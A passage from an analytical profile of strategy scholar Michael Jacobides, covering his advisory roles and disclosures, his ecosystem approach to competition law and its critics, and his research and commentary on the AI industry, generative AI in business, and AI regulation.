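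Parliament passed the reform in January 2022 as Law 4886/2022. Karagiannis (2024), in *The Modernisation of Greek Competition Law*, lists Article 1A among the most important changes, along with new merger procedures and letters of comfort for agreements that serve the public interest. The list does not include an ecosystem rule. The government may have dropped the ecosystem rule because the Digital Markets Act was on its way and made a separate Greek rule seem unnecessary, but this is a guess.

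Jacobides had stopped advising the HCC by 2026, when the agency Speakers Associates described him as a former adviser. The exact date is uncertain because other profiles still list the post without an end date. He may have left when Lianos did, in January 2024, but nothing confirms this. The HCC is the only competition authority named in his biographies.

### Interests and disclosure

Jacobides has advised technology companies and a regulator while writing about both. Evolution Ltd lists Spotify, SAP, Nokia and Huawei among the companies he has worked with on strategy. In 2008 he helped Intel respond to changes in mobile devices and consumer electronics, and Intel later became a leading example in his research on the computer industry.

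None of the five main Big Tech companies appears in his published client lists, which are selective. Some of the listed companies have an interest in how governments treat Big Tech. Spotify, for example, competes with Apple in music streaming and distributes its app through Apple's App Store. Evolution has also worked on regulation. Martin Creaner, a former chief executive of the telecoms industry association TM Forum, describes a project with the firm on the EU's approach to data policy and competition.

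Jacobides is open about his main roles. His biography at ProMarket, which published an article of his on competition and ecosystems, lists BCG, Evolution, the HCC and the law commission, as well as his work with companies on policy and regulation. In the article that won the *California Management Review* prize, he wrote that it drew on two four-month projects done through Evolution. Evolution also acknowledges its part in his research on generative AI with the Institute of Directors.

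These disclosures list the organisations he works with but not the clients behind each project. His website and Evolution's list many of the clients, but generally without dates or fees, so it is hard to tell which engagements overlapped with his work for the HCC. There appears to be no published criticism of him for combining these roles, and no public reply from him on the subject. There is also no evidence that a client influenced his research or his advice to the HCC.

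## How did he come to write about Big Tech and AI, and what has he argued?

Jacobides's research on ecosystems led him to write about Big Tech, which in turn led him to AI. His doctoral thesis covered information technology only as something that changed how mortgage lenders worked. By 2018 one of his main examples was Apple, whose products many other firms build on. His 2019 World Economic Forum paper with Sundararajan and Van Alstyne was subtitled "Enabling the Digital Economy". A year later he was writing about how to regulate the companies that enabled that economy.

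In July 2020 he called in *Forbes* for a "New Platform Deal" to govern Big Tech. *Regulating Big Tech in Europe* (Jacobides, 2021), a white paper first released in December 2020, examined Google, Apple and Facebook and urged regulators to study how each company makes its money. In January 2021, shortly after the European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act, he published an article that praised the Commission's work on the details but raised questions about its overall approach.

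That April, Jacobides (2021), in *What Drives and Defines Digital Platform Power?*, offered five questions for judging how powerful a platform is, and used apps on Apple's devices as his illustration:

- Is the platform the only way to reach a large group of consumers?
- Is it hard for users to switch to another platform, or to use several at once?
- Could the platform lose individual sellers without much harm to itself?
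- Do network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, force sellers to be on several platforms?
- Does the platform's existing base of buyers and sellers keep rivals out?

A regulator can look for evidence on each of these. For instance, it can count how many iPhone owners also carry an Android phone.

### Why a single market can hide Apple's power

Competition authorities usually begin by defining a market, meaning a set of products that customers treat as substitutes, and then look at each firm's share of it. Jacobides and Ioannis Lianos, then president of the HCC, argued that this method misses much of the power of Big Tech. They wanted authorities to look at the whole ecosystem, such as a phone together with its operating system, app store and apps. They first made the case in Greece's contribution to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development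 (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, for its *Competition Economics of Digital Ecosystems* (2020). They then developed it at length in *Ecosystems and competition law in theory and practice* (2021), in the journal that Jacobides co-edits.

Their argument depends on a distinction that Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer introduced in *Distinguishing between Platforms and Ecosystems* (2020). In a multi-product ecosystem, a customer uses several connected products, such as Apple's phone, watch and online storage. In a multi-actor ecosystem, independent firms such as app developers add their own products. Apple has both, and each strengthens the other.

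Suppose a developer sells a meditation app for £10 a month. A competition authority that looks only at phones sees Apple competing with Samsung and others, and may well decide that Apple is not dominant. But a customer who owns an iPhone, an Apple Watch and years of purchased apps has good reasons to stay with Apple, even if a rival makes a slightly better phone. To reach that customer through an iPhone app, the developer has to accept Apple's terms. In a 2021 article for ProMarket, Jacobides and Lianos described terms that included a 30% commission and a ban on developers using their own payment systems inside apps. The developer would hand over £3 of every £10. If she refused, she would lose all her iPhone customers, and Apple would still have many other meditation apps.

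Apple's share of the phone market doesn't show this imbalance. The number of rivals also doesn't show how hard they compete, since Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year for search traffic.

Jacobides and Lianos also imagined a world economy made up of only Apple, Google and Amazon, all selling everything. They wrote that traditional measures "would find no fault". This is an exaggeration, because if each company had a third of every market, an authority reviewing a merger would call all of those markets highly concentrated. But none of the three would normally count as dominant with that share, so the rules against abusing dominance might not apply.

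Apple's power also has limits. *Counter-orchestration in Platform Ecosystems* describes how developers forced the company to change its rules. Developers may have more influence when they act together than when they act alone.

### Is the idea too vague to enforce?

Jacobides and Lianos admitted from the start that they had not worked out the details. In the OECD note they asked where an ecosystem ends, how to judge competition between ecosystems, and how to measure dominance within one. They also worried that a badly designed rule could protect older companies from ecosystems that simply competed in a new way.

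Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks these problems are serious enough to keep the idea out of American law for now. Yoo (2025) points out in *Ecosystems in Competition Law* that the law already covers aftermarkets (such as spare parts for a machine the customer already owns), bundles, and firms that work at several stages of production. He can't see what "ecosystem" adds, and fears it will become a label for any large digital company. The abstract of *Do Ecosystems Exist in EU Competition Law?* also questions whether there is a distinct legal theory behind the word.

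Yoo also objects to the test that Jacobides and Lianos proposed, which asks whether an ecosystem is of "paramount importance" to other firms, because a company can become important by making better products. Samsung tried to build an alternative to Google's Android and gave up on it for phones, and Huawei needed more than a decade to launch its own. Android's position may therefore reflect how hard it is to build a mobile operating system, and Yoo argues that penalising Google for succeeding would discourage future investment.

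This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the Greek proposal did not make importance alone an offence. The authority also had to identify an abuse and explain what harm it did. Ordinary competition law treats dominance the same way.

The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because somebody still has to decide which conduct is abusive, and the size of a fee doesn't settle that. In an August 2024 article for *Fortune*, Jacobides and his co-authors noted that Meta had charged creators up to 47.5% on sales of virtual goods in its metaverse, which fewer than 200,000 people a month were using, according to Evolution Ltd. Creators could easily stay away, so the fee was mainly Meta's problem. Apple's lower fee raises more concern because developers can't easily leave. An authority would have to measure how much developers depend on Apple.

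A case in Brazil shows how the argument can go wrong in practice. In May 2025 the country's competition authority upheld temporary measures against Apple's App Store rules, and the case settled that December. The authority had defined the market as Apple's own operating system. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank usually sceptical of antitrust intervention, argues in *Apple in Brazil’s Antitrust Orchard* that this made Apple dominant by definition. That is a fair criticism of the decision, but not quite of Jacobides and Lianos, who had argued against fitting ecosystems into the traditional concept of a market.

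In *Ecosystem Competition*, a presentation to a debate in Washington, Lianos (2026) replied that authorities need not define a market if they can show power or harm to competition. He listed seven types of power but said that only three have established measures or models. The other four include power that comes from one side's greater dependence, from seeing other firms' information, and from shaping the industry's architecture. The ecosystem argument depends most on these types. *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems* (Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt, 2026) had already classified types of power and governance in ecosystems, but it did not provide a way to measure them.

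Courts can use part of the idea without a new law. In its Google Android judgment, the EU's General Court accepted that judging a company's strength may require looking across several connected markets. The Greek rule would have gone further and tested the idea in practice. Lianos, who led the drafting and so is well informed but hardly neutral, says the rule was lost to "opposition from telecom oligopoly and business interests".

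### Who does what in AI

Jacobides published his main academic paper on AI, *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, in the journal *Strategy Science* in 2021, with Stefano Brusoni of ETH Zurich and François Candelon of BCG. They studied who makes AI, who uses it and who earns money from it. Jacobides had earlier asked similar questions about mortgages. Economists had mostly studied how AI would affect productivity and jobs.

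They drew on a large survey of companies, 37 interviews with executives and a review of 30 BCG projects. They divided the work into three parts:

- **Enablement** covers the things AI needs, such as chips, data storage and computing power.
- **Production** is the building of models and of the tools that developers use to make them.
- **Consumption** is the use of AI for a particular job.

A bank that uses AI to catch fraud, for example, may rent computing power from Amazon, buy the model from a specialist and run it on its own payments. Each payment it checks can supply data that improves the model. Jacobides and colleagues thought this made AI unusual, since a steam engine doesn't improve with use.

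They found that a few companies dominated enablement and production, especially Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. These companies had developed AI for their own businesses, such as search and online shopping. They also rented out computing power, so they gained when others used AI. This helps explain why Google gave away much of TensorFlow, its software for building models. Free tools attracted developers and created more demand for computing.

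The same companies were strong in research. Google had more papers than any university at the two leading machine-learning conferences in 2019. Between 2014 and 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind hired 23 tenured or tenure-track professors, and Amazon hired 17.

Jacobides and his co-authors concluded that the need "to stop too much power shifting from states to firms" gave governments a better reason to put public money into AI than the usual argument for subsidies. Economists often favour subsidies for technologies with many uses because the inventor can't collect all the benefits, but Big Tech was already paying for much of AI.

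The evidence is better on what the companies did than on how much power they had. Jacobides and his co-authors acknowledged that they had no details of the market power or profit margins of the big cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. Their finding of dominance therefore rests mainly on which companies were present at each stage. BCG, which sells advice on AI, also supplied many of the projects and contacts.

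### Does Big Tech still dominate AI?

The finding has held up well for computing power but not for models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, published in 2026, tracks which developers offer the best performance at a given price. Over three years, the number of these leading developers rose from two to eight, including both Big Tech companies and newer specialists from the United States and China. A developer usually kept its place for only a few months. The number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

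A company can reach this frontier with a cheap model that is merely good, so the eight developers there may not all make the most powerful models. Still, the prices suggest real competition. The OECD found that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

*Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a post on the International Center for Law & Economics' blog, Truth on the Market, adds that OpenAI, the most visible company in consumer AI, is not one of the Big Tech firms. The 2021 paper's categories don't obviously fit OpenAI or Anthropic, which make leading models of their own. Its "AI giants" did everything themselves, while its smaller "AI creators" relied on the giants for basic models.

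But both depend on larger companies for computing power and have taken large investments from them. According to the OECD, the three biggest cloud companies had 74% of the world market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Jacobides and colleagues had already named Nvidia as the leader in AI chips, but it is not one of the Big Tech firms either. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend $660 billion in 2026.

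If computing power is the bottleneck, cheap models won't necessarily weaken the companies that supply it and may even help them, just as better bicycle frames help the only maker of good gears. The OECD also warns that cloud companies could favour their own models or bundle them with other services.

Jacobides and his co-authors were less successful at predicting how the technology would develop. They expected AI to need much more specialisation by industry, which they thought might shift power away from Big Tech. Instead, general-purpose models learned to write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Specialists still build products on these models, but the models themselves have become less specialised.

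### What he tells managers about generative AI

Since 2023 Jacobides has written mostly for managers, and mostly about generative AI. He has advised fairly consistently that a company can't use a list of tasks that AI can do to predict what will happen to its business.

He has also made claims about what AI can't do, and these have held up less well. In 2021 he and his co-authors gave the example of a driverless car that films a person gesturing at the roadside. They wrote that a human would understand the gesture from its context, but the software might not. Current models can often interpret such scenes, although driverless cars still have trouble with unusual situations.

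In September 2023 he wrote "GenAI Will Change The World. But There Are Still Things It Can't Do" for *Forbes*. According to Evolution Ltd's summary, consultants in one study produced work up to 42% better when they used AI, but AI did worse than people on business problems with right and wrong answers. Training people to use the tools made their results worse. Today's models are far better at such problems, so the comparison is out of date. The result about training may have held up better, since it concerned how people used the tools, but a single experiment from 2023 is weak evidence of how they use them now.

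By November 2024 he was comparing AI to an engine that is not much use without the rest of the vehicle, because a company also needs good data, trained staff and new ways of working. The 2021 paper had reported some evidence for this from a survey by BCG and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only 11% of companies saw significant financial benefits from AI, but the likelihood of such benefits was 73% among those that reorganised so that people and machines learned from each other. Some of that difference probably arose because well-run companies are better at reorganising and at most other things.

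In January 2025 Jacobides, Candelon and two co-authors argued in *Fortune* that mid-sized companies might be "just right" for generative AI. Large companies were ahead, with 46% reporting medium or high maturity in using it, against 28% of mid-sized ones. But the four writers expected large companies' extra layers of management and more entrenched habits to slow them down as the technology improved. This was a change of emphasis from 2021, when Jacobides had expected AI to favour companies that were already strong. The percentages support the claim that large companies were ahead, but not the forecast that mid-sized ones would catch up.

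That August he wrote in *Management Today* that generative AI would not soon replace professional services firms, though it would change them profoundly. Such firms are still in business, so the claim has held so far. His view of what AI can do has since changed. In September 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that it could perform many of the tasks that once justified a firm's price, but they still denied that this determined the firm's future.

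Suppose a law firm charges £5,000 to draft a contract that AI can now draft for almost nothing. The firm is in trouble if its clients were paying for the document, but if they were paying for a lawyer to negotiate the deal and take responsibility for it, the firm can use the same AI to cut its costs.

Much of his evidence comes from company directors. One study, which Evolution Ltd posted in March 2026, followed the views of 531 directors in Britain through surveys, discussions and interviews. This is a good way to find out what directors expect, but they can all be wrong, as the carmakers were about modules. A study from September 2026 examined when AI changes which firm does which work, using 33 interviews and the websites of 626 firms from 2017 to 2025. This evidence is closer to what firms do, although a firm can change its website much faster than its business.

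His December 2025 guide to ecosystems for the government of Catalonia deals with the same question. He argues that AI makes it cheaper to find partners and coordinate with them, and that ecosystems are replacing single firms as the unit of competition. These are the transaction costs of his thesis, and lowering them should encourage firms to share work with partners. But AI can also make it cheaper for a firm to do a job itself. A small hotel that once needed a translator, a designer and a marketing agency may now need none of them. Which effect is stronger probably varies by industry.

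In January 2026 he wrote about the AI companies' finances in *Sifted*, a publication about European start-ups, and called the AI boom the "biggest freemium product demo in history". (A freemium product has a free basic version and charges for more.) He expected investors to force the companies to charge more. This could happen despite the fall in prices that the OECD measured, because those are prices per unit of text. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more text for each task, so a customer's total bill can still rise.

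### Regulation, safety and loss of control

His main work on AI regulation is *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation* (2025), written with Annabelle Gawer, his co-author on the theory of ecosystems, and Nikolaus Lang and David Zuluaga Martínez of BCG. Jacobides and his colleagues argue that a country's rules for AI reflect its domestic politics and its position in the world. A few "supplier states" make generative AI and want influence abroad, while most countries are "adopter states" that mainly use the technology. This division and Big Tech's lobbying lead to inconsistent rules and make it harder for new companies to compete.

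The distinction is useful but rough. France, for example, has a well-known developer in Mistral and still relies heavily on American AI.

According to Evolution Ltd, the paper identifies three ways in which regulation fails: rules can become outdated, courts can end up making them one lawsuit at a time, and users can become locked into one company's ecosystem. Jacobides and his co-authors propose overseeing models, their deployment and the wider system separately, with experts from each sector involved. For a hospital that uses AI to read scans, this would presumably mean one set of duties for the model's developer and another for the hospital. A regulator would also watch whether too many hospitals depended on the same supplier.

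They want governments to use regulation to design markets as well as to reduce risk. The risks Jacobides writes about are mostly economic and political, such as concentrated power and dependence on a few suppliers.

He has written very little about AI safety in the sense of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control. None of the AI articles and papers that Evolution Ltd lists from 2021 to September 2026 is about either problem. Oversight of models could include tests for dangerous abilities, and he belongs to the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, but he appears to have said nothing publicly about loss of control.
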